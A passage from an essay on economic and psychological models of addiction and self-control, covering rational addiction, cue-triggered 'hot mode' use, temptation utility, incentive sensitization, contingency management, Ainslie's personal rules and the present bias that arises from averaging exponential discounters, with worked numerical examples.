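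Calling the original model "unfalsifiable" seems too strong. It would have been evidence against the model if smokers had ignored announced taxes, and the deposit accounts do count against it. The word is fairer to use of a theory that explains away each failed attempt to quit as an experiment and each complaint about addiction as a remark about costs.

Defenders can reply that a model need only predict. Smokers don't have to solve differential equations, as long as their purchases change as if they did. Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005), in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, accept a version of this. A theory with plainly false assumptions can be a convenient way to bundle facts that economists would otherwise struggle to keep in mind, but its users may derive only what follows from those facts. Rational addiction theory can therefore summarize how cigarette sales respond to prices,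 but economists can't use it to infer that smokers are carrying out a plan they approve of, although they often have. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, notes that the model makes addiction a subset of rational behaviour, which would call for no more government attention than any other consumption choice.

Purchases alone can't support that inference. Gruber and Köszegi show that with quadratic utility, smoking is a linear function of the stock for both consistent and present-biased smokers. At a constant price, someone who followed the first smoker's path in the table might be carrying out a plan they endorse, or might be giving in every day and wishing they could stop. The fitted function would be the same either way. Unlike Shah's construction, this function could have been wrong about how smoking changes, but a good fit wouldn't show that the smoker wants the outcomes the function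 ranks highest, or would keep pursuing them if offered a way to stop.

An experiment can avoid part of this problem by supplying the utility function. In *Do Addicts Behave Rationally?*, Fehr and Zych (1998) gave laboratory subjects payoffs structured like an addiction, which let the researchers calculate the best path of consumption instead of inferring it from the subjects' choices. The subjects consistently consumed more than was best for them. An economist who saw only those choices could have looked for a more impatient utility function to fit them, and would have mistaken errors for preferences.

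## The addict who wants to stop

In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely, and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, think an economic theory of addiction should explain these figures, and also why addicts sometimes call their drug use a mistake while they are doing it. They cite the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein's description of a heroin user who rushed out of the house to find the drug while knowing that this was disastrous.

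A rational addict makes no such mistakes, and a present-biased smoker prefers the cigarette when lighting it. Bernheim and Rangel argue that some drug use doesn't follow from the user's preferences. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed a rival model in which this use does follow from preferences, because those preferences depend partly on how hard it is to resist.

### Hot mode and cold mode

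In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person makes two decisions in each period. The first is where to spend that period. They can expose themselves to the drug, for example by going to a party where people are using it. They can avoid it by staying at home or attending a support group. Or they can enter a residential clinic, where they can't get the drug. They always make this decision in a cold mode, in which they consider every option and forecast the consequences correctly.

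The person then encounters random cues, such as a smell or a television advertisement, which may switch them into a hot mode. In the cold mode they decide whether to use the drug, but in the hot mode they use it if they can, whatever they prefer.

The probability of entering the hot mode depends on the person's surroundings and history. Each period of use moves the person one step up a scale of addiction, and each period without the drug moves them one step down, though never back to the level of someone who has never tried it. For anyone who has tried the drug, the probability is always above zero, is higher at the party than at home, and stays the same or rises with each step up the scale.

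The cold mode treats this probability as a fact to plan around. Suppose a drinker values an evening at a party at 10, an evening at home at 8 and a night in a clinic, after its costs, at 3. Drinking adds 4. The chance of entering the hot mode is 60% at the party and 20% at home. Let *D* be the harm that one night's drinking does to the drinker's future, discounted to tonight. The plans worth considering then have these values:

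- Go to the party and drink: 10 + 4 − *D*
- Go to the party and try not to drink: 10 + 0.6 × (4 − *D*)
- Stay at home and try not to drink: 8 + 0.2 × (4 − *D*)
- Enter the clinic: 3

Someone who means to drink has no reason to avoid cues, so staying at home to drink is never the best plan.

| *D* | Party, drink | Party, try not to | Home, try not to | Clinic | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
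| 2 | 12 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 3 | Party, drink |
| 6 | 8 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 3 | Party, try not to |
| 20 | −6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3 | Home, try not to |
| 40 | −26 | −11.6 | 0.8 | 3 | Clinic |

When *D* is 6, the drinker goes to the party intending to stay sober and drinks on 60% of such evenings. Bernheim and Rangel call this half-hearted abstention. If each step up the scale does more damage than the last, a drinker who has a run of bad luck will start staying home and eventually enter the clinic. The damage can also level off once someone has lost their job, friends and health. *D* then falls, and the person may again choose to use, which is how Bernheim and Rangel explain long-term crack and heroin users who have given up trying to stop. They also describe heroin users who have no wish to stay clean but enter clinics because a break from the drug restores the high.

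So not everything an addict does is a mistake, and a drink that is a mistake can look much like one that isn't. When *D* is 20, the drinker stays at home. If a cue strikes at home, the evening is worth 8 + 4 − 20 = −8, instead of the 8 it would have been worth sober. The drinker loses 16 units by their own standards, even though no trader exploits them and they didn't plan badly. A pill that blocked the hot mode for one night would be worth 5.2 units to this person, who could then go to the party and stay sober. It would be worth nothing to the drinker in the top row, who intends to drink anyway.

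### Why use in the hot mode counts as a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel assume that the drinker has the same preferences in both modes, including a steady rate of discounting, but that the brain represents the decision differently. In the hot mode, the drinker's attention narrows to the drug and the high, leaving out other options and consequences. The drinker therefore does something they would reject, by the preferences they have at that moment, if they considered everything. The present-biased planner who pays to swap back makes no such mistake, because that planner wants the swap on the day.

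The psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with children are part of the evidence that attention alone can change a choice. A child could have a small prize, such as one piece of candy, at any time by calling the experimenter, or a larger prize by waiting for the experimenter to return. Children waited longer if the experimenter covered the small prize. Having a toy helped too, even though children in a control group showed no interest in it. Similarly, recovering addicts are less likely to give in to a craving if someone reminds them of consequences they already know about. Such a reminder shouldn't affect someone who has already taken everything into account.

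Cues may instead change what people prefer. A drinker who craves a drink would then be getting what they want by drinking, much as a hungry person does by eating. Bernheim and Rangel accept that cues may have both effects, but leave changes of taste out of the model to study attention by itself. To that extent, they assume that use in the hot mode is a mistake.

Bernheim and Rangel have an argument against the simplest alternative to their view, a rational addict whose tastes respond to cues. If cravings only made a drug more worth having, patients would prefer a clinic that supplied it whenever a craving struck. Real patients often choose clinics because they won't supply it, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking physically unpleasant. But an addict who is present-biased and knows it would also want a clinic that refuses. Bernheim and Rangel have other arguments against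 present bias. Reminders shouldn't sway someone whose choices follow their preferences at the time. Models of present-biased addicts also assume that past use makes the next dose more worth having, whereas many users find that the high weakens. And some addicts say that a different choice would have left them better off at the time as well as later, which the people in those models would never believe.

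Goldstein's heroin user does not fit well with the model he is used to support. In the model, people can regret a drug while taking it only if they return to the cold mode straight afterwards. This man knew he was heading for disaster while he was still looking for heroin, so he was still aware of the consequences. His case sounds more like akrasia than a failure of attention.

### Paying to remove a burger from the menu

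Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. Each dish has a commitment utility *u*, which is what it is worth to her when nothing else is available, and a temptation utility *v*, which measures her urge for it. A menu *A* is worth

*W*(*A*) = max over *A* of (*u* + *v*) − max over *A* of *v*

At lunch she orders the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. If another dish is more tempting, resisting it lowers her utility by the difference in *v*.

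Suppose the salad has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the burger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 5.

- A menu with only the salad is worth (10 + 0) − 0 = 10.
- A menu with only the burger is worth (4 + 5) − 5 = 4.
- With both on the menu, *u* + *v* is 10 for the salad and 9 for the burger, so she orders the salad. The burger's *v* is the highest, so the menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

In the morning she would therefore give up to 5 units to eat somewhere that serves only salad, even though she would eat salad in either place.

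If the burger's *v* rises to 8, its *u* + *v* becomes 12, so she orders it. The menu with both dishes is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the burger, and she would give up as much as 6 units for the salad restaurant. Lecture slides from Columbia University point out that the model covers both reasons for avoiding a tempting menu, the fear of giving in and the effort of resisting, and that temptation affects her only when she chooses from a menu, not between menus. The model would need changing for someone who is tempted by a restaurant's smell while choosing where to eat.

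Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person ranks menus by a formula of this kind if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies independence and Set Betweenness. The first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to menus. To illustrate independence, suppose she prefers the salad menu, worth 10, to the menu with both dishes, worth 5. If a coin toss might send her to the burger restaurant instead, these values become 7 and 4.5, and the order stays the same. Set Betweenness, the one new condition, requires that a menu combining two others be no better than the better of them and no worse than the worse.

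She is therefore an expected-utility maximizer who pays to restrict her own choices. Unlike the textbook agent, she can be worse off with more options. The textbook agent values a menu as highly as its best item, but none of the four axioms requires this.

A trader could still take money from her if she didn't expect the trader to return. Suppose the burger's *v* is 8 and each unit of money counts as one unit of *u*. In the morning she has a burger voucher, and the trader swaps it for a salad voucher for a fee of 1. At lunch the trader brings a burger and offers to swap back for another 1. In *u* + *v*, the burger is now worth 12 − 1 = 11 and the salad 10, so she accepts and ends up with the burger, 2 units poorer. If she had known the trader would return, she would have seen that the salad voucher gave her a choice between both dishes. That choice is worth only 11 − 8 = 3 to her, less than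 the burger voucher she already had, so she would have refused the first swap. Her ranking of menus was consistent, but she lost money because she was wrong about which menu she was getting.

### The same choices with and without a change of taste

When she gives in to the burger, her choices match those of a sophisticated planner whose tastes change between morning and lunch. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) makes the point with a consumer who puts money in an asset she can't spend early. On the usual reading, the consumer's earlier self wants to save and her later self wants to spend, so locking the money away helps the earlier self and harms the later one.

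On their alternative reading, her ranking stays the same throughout. In the lunch example, eating salad with no burger available is worth 10, eating the burger with salad available is worth 4, and eating salad with the burger available is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Once both dishes are available, ordering the burger is her best option, and she would have agreed in the morning.

Gul and Pesendorfer prefer this reading because it gives a clear answer about welfare without having to decide which self counts, but that doesn't show the reading is true. Evidence that could separate the two readings comes from people who resist temptation. A planner with changing tastes pays to remove only options she would otherwise take, so a change of taste can't explain why someone would pay to remove a burger she correctly expects not to eat.

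The model also accounts for people who choose a larger, later reward in advance but a smaller one when it is immediate. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, extend it to a consumer who is tempted in every period to spend everything she has. Waiting for the larger reward takes self-control only if she could have the smaller one now, so her choice can reverse when the smaller reward becomes immediate, even though her ranking of choice problems stays the same.

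Bernheim and Rangel object that the explanation works only if removing the drug removes the craving, and many addicts enter clinics expecting to have cravings there. In some settings, though, cravings depend on whether the drug is available. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight and start to want a cigarette near the end.

Another limitation, which Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge, is that Set Betweenness excludes temptations that arise at random, such as those triggered by the cues in Bernheim and Rangel's model. *Temptation Driven Preferences* builds on Gul and Pesendorfer's work and allows for uncertainty about temptation, partly because some intuitive responses to temptation are hard to explain without that uncertainty.

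### Wanting without liking

The observation about flight attendants appears in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review by the psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024). They distinguish "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or its cues, from liking, the pleasure the reward gives.

The distinction between wanting and liking came from experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human infants do. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, without any sign that they liked it more.

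According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated bouts of drug use make this system more reactive in vulnerable people. Cues then trigger stronger and stronger wanting, whether or not the drug gives as much pleasure as before. The change can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal ends. It doesn't happen to everyone, and only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

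Several findings in humans fit this account:

- Parkinson's patients, who have too little dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Among those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble or shop. Some patients take far more of the medicine L-dopa than their doctors prescribe, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.
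- In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more as time passed, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.
- Cocaine users in a laboratory could press a button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both buttons gave a placebo, and often insisted that they had tried both equally. In fact they had pressed the cocaine button more.

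In the most extreme case, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat encountered an electrified rod. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, which *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls useful but incomplete because it concentrates on what drives motivation and neglects what should restrain it. Some researchers doubt that opioid addiction depends on dopamine, and another recent review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, examines that question. Robinson and Berridge reply that opioids raise dopamine release indirectly, and that cues for heroin and fentanyl activate the same system.

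Bernheim and Rangel use earlier versions of these findings to support their claim that addicts make mistakes. They equate liking with a person's preferences and wanting with the process that produces choices. But liking alone doesn't establish what a person prefers, because people often have good reason to do things they don't enjoy, such as getting up at three in the morning to feed a baby. Wanting without liking shows that people can pursue something out of proportion to the pleasure it gives them. To show that someone is acting against their own evaluation, we also need evidence of that evaluation, such as a sincere and lasting wish to stop.

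### Drug use that responds to incentives

If addicts couldn't help using drugs, paying them to stop should make no difference. Clinics have tested this many times with contingency management, a treatment that gives patients vouchers, prizes or money for meeting a goal, typically a urine test that shows no drugs.

*Comparison of Treatments for Cocaine Use Disorder Among Adults*, a meta-analysis of 157 clinical trials with 15,842 participants, found that only contingency management, which pays patients for meeting treatment goals, was significantly associated with negative tests for cocaine, according to ISSUP's summary. The payments are modest. In early 2025 the US government raised its annual cap on them to $750, according to the Recovery Research Institute.

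The effects of contingency management may outlast the payments. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, a Canadian trial of incentives for attending treatment, cites a meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments. Coughlin and colleagues (2025) followed US Veterans Health Administration patients with stimulant use disorder. According to NEJM Clinician, they compared 1,481 patients who started contingency management with 1,481 matched patients who didn't. The treated patients had a 41% lower risk of death, and Addiction Policy Forum reports that the difference remained significant after adjustment for other illnesses. However, the study wasn't randomized, so the patients who started treatment may have been more determined to stop using stimulants.

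Incentives don't work equally well for every drug. For cannabis, *Effectiveness and safety of psychosocial interventions for the treatment of cannabis use* found little sign that paying for abstinence adds to the effect of therapy. The estimated odds ratio for continuous abstinence was 1.81, but the 95% confidence interval (0.61 to 5.41) is compatible with anything from harm to a large benefit.

The psychologist Gene Heyman uses evidence of this kind in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) to argue that addiction is voluntary. He counts behaviour as voluntary if its consequences can change it, and most people who become addicted eventually quit, many of them without treatment, as work and family come to matter more. The philosopher Hanna Pickard also rejects the idea that addicts have lost control of what they do. The title of her book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but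 Cocaine* (2026) refers to experiments in which isolated rats pressed a lever for cocaine until they died. Bernheim and Rangel had cited such experiments as evidence that cocaine can override every other drive. According to a summary on the podcast site Poddtoppen, Pickard replies that both rats and people behave differently when they have alternatives or company.

According to New Books Network, Pickard thinks it is a false choice to see addiction as either a brain disease or a moral failing. She wants to explain why people keep using a drug despite such harm to themselves. According to Publishers Weekly's review, she doesn't expect one answer to fit everyone.

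Robinson and Berridge accept that addicts can respond to rewards and threats, and that they often choose when to use drugs. They still think "compulsive" fits, in a motivational sense. They compare addiction to starvation, which makes food almost irresistible but doesn't make eating involuntary. A person may resist such an urge many times, but recovery requires resisting it every time, and a single failure may start a binge.

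Contingency management can succeed even if incentives have no effect in the hot mode, as Bernheim and Rangel assume. Suppose the drinker for whom *D* is 6 is offered a reward worth 5 for a sober night. Going to the party and trying not to drink is now worth 8.8 + 0.4 × 5 = 10.8, and staying at home is worth 7.6 + 0.8 × 5 = 11.6. The drinker therefore stays at home, which lowers the chance of drinking from 60% to 20%.

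A small clinic study suggests that surroundings affect how well the rewards work. *Real‐World Implementation of Contingency Management and Benefits of a Controlled Environment* reports that 17 patients averaged 2.2 weeks of continuous abstinence, but patients who had just left a hospital, residential programme or similar setting averaged 8.3 weeks. This is weak evidence because the study had so few patients and no random assignment.

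A sharper test would offer the reward after a craving had started, when it was too late to change surroundings. Bernheim and Rangel's model implies that the reward would then have no effect. Robinson and Berridge would expect it to work sometimes, as would Heyman. The trials of contingency management mostly can't distinguish between these views, because patients know about the reward days in advance. But the trials do rule out the view that reasons have no influence on addicts' drug use.

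### Whether a compulsive act reveals a preference

For many economists, as for Bales, an act reveals a preference by definition, which rules out akrasia. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, traces this definition to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to build a theory of consumers using only their observable choices. Ostapiuk proposes looking at people's intentions instead, because intentions show what people really want better than choices made out of desire do.

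Intentions are useful evidence, but they can be wrong too. Ostapiuk discusses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which Captain Ahab's crew hold him down while a blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them to stop, but afterwards seems glad to be alive. Schelling doubted that this gratitude settles whether the pain was worth it, since Ahab is no longer in pain when he feels it. Similarly, a smoker who resolves to quit on a comfortable Sunday may underestimate how hard it will be not to smoke on Wednesday.

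Whether an addict is doing what he wants probably differs from one act to another. The heroin user who enters a clinic to restore the high, and then goes back to heroin as planned, is doing what he wants. Goldstein's heroin user, who thought he was heading for disaster, doesn't seem to be doing what he wants. The cocaine users who pressed one button more than the other revealed a tendency, but they didn't know they had it and didn't endorse it.

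Where the act does reveal a preference, Gul and Pesendorfer show that the axioms can hold for choices between menus. A person could violate their formula, for example by ranking a combined menu above both of its parts, so it is not an empty redescription like Shah's. But under the formula, salad eaten when a burger is available is a different outcome from salad eaten when it is the only option. Money pumps usually depend on treating such outcomes as the same, as Gustafsson's does. No utility function over meals alone fits a woman who pays to eat at a salad-only restaurant but orders a burger everywhere else. Someone who knew only that she maximizes expected utility, and had seen only her lunches, would wrongly expect her to choose the restaurant with burgers.

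When an act doesn't reveal a preference, coherence arguments apply only to the part of the person that plans. Bernheim and Rangel's drinker satisfies the axioms in the cold mode and still loses 16 units on a bad night. That loss gives the planner a reason to avoid parties, take disulfiram or enter a clinic, but no reason to make any preferences more consistent, because the planner's are already consistent and the hot mode has none. To predict what the drinker will do, we need the trigger probabilities as well as the utility function.

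Both models imply that the person would accept a cure at any time they were able to consider it. Bernheim and Rangel's drinker makes every decision except the last in the cold mode. Even with the burger in front of her, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would rather lose the urge and enjoy the salad, which would then be worth 10 instead of 2. This is simpler than the case of the present-biased planner, who would choose different reforms on different days. Robinson and Berridge's account is less reassuring, because it holds that a motivational compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". If so, an addict might ask for treatment in the morning and refuse it in the evening, when they could take the drug instead.

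## A mind divided between patient and impatient motives

An addict who asks for treatment in the morning and refuses it in the evening can look like two people with different aims. We can treat each side as a subagent, a part of an agent that we model as having its own consistent preferences. Nobody could then pump money from either subagent alone, but whether someone could pump money from the whole person depends on how the subagents share control.

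On one account of this kind, akrasia is disagreement between subsystems. Suppose someone resolves to stop checking their phone when bored but keeps doing it. The brain's planning systems favour letting the mind wander, while a well-rewarded habit favours the phone. Each system in effect bids for control of the body, and some bids carry more weight, such as those from systems that guard against serious harm. The habit survives because the mind as a whole hasn't concluded that the change would be an improvement. This would explain why people quickly drop some habits, when the alternative is plainly better, but struggle with others. However, if the winning bid always counts as the whole mind's judgement, nobody can act against their own judgement. Defining a preference as a disposition to choose has the same drawback. The account also leaves open whether all the subsystems could do better by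 making a deal.

### Five choices decided together

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks self-control is such a deal, in which the parties are the same person at different times. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie 2012) bases this theory on the hyperbolic curve that psychologists use, on which a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*). If *k*, which measures impatience, is 1 per day, then 100 units in three days are worth 100/4, or 25, so the person takes 30 units now instead.

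Now suppose the person will face the same choice every ten days and must decide today whether to take the smaller reward or the larger one in all of the first five choices.

| Day of the choice | Value today of 30 units that day | Value today of 100 units three days later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 25.00 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 7.14 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 4.17 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 2.94 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 2.27 |
| All five | 35.86 | 41.52 |

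An agent that decides on all five choices together picks the larger, later rewards instead. It prefers the smaller reward on day 0 only because that reward is immediate, and the other four small rewards are delayed. The hyperbolic curve is nearly flat at long delays, so waiting another three days reduces a reward's value only slightly.

Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. With a daily discount factor δ, the choice on day *n* is between 30δ^*n* and 100δ^(*n* + 3). Dividing both by δ^*n* leaves 30 and 100δ³, whatever the day. If the smaller reward is worth more today, it is worth more in all five comparisons, so the five smaller rewards are also worth more in total.

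Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can also make bundling choices effective. With β = 0.25 and δ = 1, the first choice is again between 30 and 25, but adding one later choice makes the totals 37.5 and 50, which reverses the preference. Ainslie objects that this works only for someone who is already patient about the distant future, and that this patience needs explaining because children and animals discount steeply. The objection is reasonable as a point about where patience comes from, but it doesn't show that bundling works only with pure hyperbolic discounting.

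Ainslie cites two experiments on bundling. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one. They then offered five such choices, several days apart. Many more students took the larger sums when they had to decide on all five at the start than when they decided one at a time, and the same happened with slices of pizza. In the other experiment, by Ainslie and John Monterosso, rats chose larger, later amounts of sugar water more often when one choice applied to the next three trials. Since rats show the effect too, it probably doesn't depend on culture or explicit reasoning. In both experiments, though, the researchers tied the choices together, which people resisting temptation in ordinary life have to do for themselves.

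### Why one drink matters

A person who is free to choose each time has a better option than either row of five. They can take the 30 today and resolve to wait on the other four occasions, which is worth 30 + 16.5 = 46.5 today. On day 10, the same reasoning will favour another exception. O'Donoghue and Rabin expected people to behave like this, which is why the procrastinators in their model keep putting things off.

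Ainslie argues that people treat today's choice as a test case for later ones. When a recovering alcoholic takes a drink, it is evidence of what they will do next time, and if they no longer expect to stay sober, they have little reason to refuse the next drink. Ainslie calls a policy maintained in this way a personal rule. He compares it to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between successive selves, although later selves can respond to a lapse only by losing confidence in the rule, not by retaliating. He also compares it to the way countries avoid using nuclear weapons for fear that their use would become general.

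By the table's numbers, a lapse today gains 5 units, while keeping the rule on the next four occasions is worth 10.7 units more today than breaking it each time. If the person will either keep the rule on all four or break it on all four, refusing today's temptation is worthwhile only if a lapse would lower the chance of keeping the rule later by more than 47 percentage points. With nine later choices at stake instead of four, the threshold falls to 32 points. The person also has to expect further temptations, because on the last occasion of a series with a known end, refusing would protect no later choices.

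Suppose the person is sure that a lapse today would end the rule. If they think they have a 60% chance of keeping the rule if they don't lapse, they stand to lose 6.4 units by lapsing, so they hold out. If they think the chance is 40%, they stand to lose only 4.3 units, so they give in. Either way, what they expect tends to come true. One lapse can therefore destroy a rule, even though the rewards and the person's impatience haven't changed.

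Ainslie accepts that his theory therefore can't predict a unique choice from a person's incentives. Two drinkers with the same tastes, discount curve and opportunities may behave differently for years because one has a record of success and the other doesn't. A utility function over drinks, money and health that fits the first will not fit the second. To describe both, an observer would need to know what each expects of themselves.

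Rules are easier to keep when exceptions are easy to recognize. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve wouldn't endanger the rest of the year, but the same reasoning could allow drinking on birthdays and Saturdays. Alcoholics can draw a clear line by not drinking at all, but dieters have to eat. Ainslie cites figures suggesting that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5% of overweight dieters achieve long-term weight loss. This gap fits his theory, though food differs from tobacco in other ways, and hunger alone could explain much of the gap.

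The fear of setting a precedent can also make a rule compulsive. Suppose that today the person can have 12 units now or 10 in three days. The 12 are both larger and sooner, so the person would prefer them however far away both rewards were. The delayed 10 are worth only 2.5 now, so taking the 12 instead gains 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 units. But if the person thinks that taking any immediate reward will end the rule, they stand to lose 10.7, so they refuse. The refusal makes sense if they are right about themselves, but if they could have made this exception safely, they have chosen a dominated option. A miser who can't buy a warm coat, or a dieter who is already dangerously thin, may be keeping a rule for this reason. On calm reflection they may judge the refusal to be a mistake, which makes the rule itself a compulsive drive, although it began as a defence against one.

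### A planner with lasting authority

Economists have more often modeled one part of the mind as having permanent authority. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) model a person as an organization. The version published in 1981 (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) describes a farsighted planner and a myopic doer, whose conflict resembles the one between a firm's owners and its managers. Owners who can't do everything themselves may forbid certain expenses or tie managers' pay to results. The planner also has to work through the doer, but can limit the doer's options, for example by putting money into a pension.

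In an essay for Chicago Booth, Thaler introduces the model with dinner guests who were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews. The guests' planners wanted them to save room for dinner, but their doers kept eating while the nuts were in reach. The guests had a self-control problem. Such problems can stop people from carrying out their best plan even if they can work out what it is, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) explained when Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics.

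Coherence arguments apply easily to this model. The planner has one set of preferences over the person's whole life, and whatever the doer wastes is a loss by the planner's standards. The planner would replace the doer with something more obedient if it could do so without sacrificing anything else it values. The planner resembles the cold mode in Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, which also plans around a part of the mind it can't directly control.

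In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2005) describes conventional theories as relying on a governing faculty, such as the ego, that values the future consistently. He thinks this assumes the patience that a theory of self-control should explain. His own theory has no such faculty. The same person can be a planner or a doer about the same drink, depending on whether they see it as one drink or as the first of many, and neither view has lasting authority over the other.

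This is compatible with a version of the coherence argument. Ainslie thinks that competition with other people can lead someone to adopt exponential discounting as a personal rule, at least for things they can measure, such as money. With practice, the rule may come to feel like a natural way of seeing the future. But the steeper discount curve remains, and if the rule requires too much patience, the person will keep breaking it. On this view, people maintain coherence about money by following a rule, and they needn't be coherent about anything else they want.

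### Two consistent motives, one inconsistent average

So far the impatience has come from a discount curve that makes preferences change as rewards approach. A divided mind can be inconsistent even if every part of it discounts exponentially. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved this for groups whose members must share one stream of consumption, and apply the result to motives within one person.

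A mind might have two motives that discount utility exponentially, one by a factor of 0.9 per period and the other by a factor of 0.5. If it gives them equal weight, the weight it puts on utility in each period is the average of theirs.

| Period | Patient motive | Impatient motive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |

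Strotz's test requires the weight on period 2 to equal the square of the weight on period 1, which is 0.70² = 0.49. The mind's weight on period 2 is 0.53, so it fails. Offered 10 units now or 13.5 one period later, it takes the 10, because 13.5 × 0.70 is only 9.45. If both rewards are delayed by one more period, the 10 units are worth 7 and the 13.5 are worth 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.16, so the mind prefers to wait for the 13.5. When the next period comes, if the motives still have equal weight, it will switch to the 10.

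The average becomes more patient at longer delays because the impatient motive gives almost no weight to any distant date, so the patient motive largely determines how distant dates compare. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of members with the same tastes but different discount factors has this kind of present bias. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on period *t* is exactly 1/(1 + *t*), which is Ainslie's curve with *k* = 1. The same choices could therefore come from one hyperbolic discounter or from a group of exponential ones.

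A trader can exploit the average of the two motives even though the scheme would not work against either motive alone. Suppose the mind is due to receive 10 units in period 1.

- In period 0 it pays 0.1 to swap them for 13.5 units in period 2.
- In period 1 it pays another 0.1 to swap back.

The mind ends up with the original 10 units less two fees, which is worse by either motive's standard than never swapping. A mind with only the patient motive would have made the first swap and kept to it, while one with only the impatient motive would have refused it. As with the naive planner, foreseeing the second swap would have been enough to prevent the loss.

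### Why no better average exists

Jackson and Yariv's theorem rules out most other methods the mind could use to combine its motives. It requires the method to be efficient, in the sense that if every member of a group prefers one stream of consumption to another, so does the group. The group must also rank streams the same way whenever they occur, and ignore periods in which two streams are identical. If the members' discount factors all differ, the only smooth utility functions that meet these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that they follow only one member's preferences.

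The proof first uses a result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that such a group must discount exponentially with a single factor. It then shows that this factor must belong to one of the members. Suppose our mind tries to compromise on 0.7, and consider a change that adds 48 units now, takes away 140 in the next period and adds 100 in the one after:

- The patient motive gains 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 3.
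- The impatient motive gains 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 3.
- With a factor of 0.7, the mind loses 48 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −1.

The compromise rules out an option that both motives favor. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a case for any discount factor that isn't a member's own. A similar construction shows that a group using one member's discount factor must also share that member's tastes. If all the members have the same discount factor, the group can average their tastes without becoming inconsistent.

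Majority voting avoids a single collective utility function, but it creates a different problem. For example, three motives with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 might vote on three plans.

| Plan | Units in periods 0, 1 and 2 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

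Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Majority voting therefore gives this mind cyclic preferences, like those of the academic who kept paying the dean. Unlike the averaging mind's ranking, these preferences violate transitivity even at a single moment. When Jackson and Yariv (2012) had groups of three vote on such plans, cycles appeared 80 to 100% as often as expected if everyone voted selfishly.

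### Sixty people choosing for others

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested whether people who combine other people's time preferences become inconsistent. In the sessions described in the working paper, 60 subjects in Los Angeles each made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three. The researchers assigned the group members' discount factors, so any inconsistency would come from combining them.

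In one pair of choices, two members of the group had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whatever the subject chose. The subject first chose between 105 units immediately and 160 units one period later. The immediate option was worth 105 to each of the two members, and the delayed one was worth 32 and 144. The second choice delayed both options by one period, so the earlier option was worth 21 and 95 to the two members, and the later one was worth 6 and 130. A subject who maximized the total would take the earlier option in the first choice (210 against 176) and the later option in the second (136 against 116).

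Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias in choices like these, and only one of the 60 was consistent throughout. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

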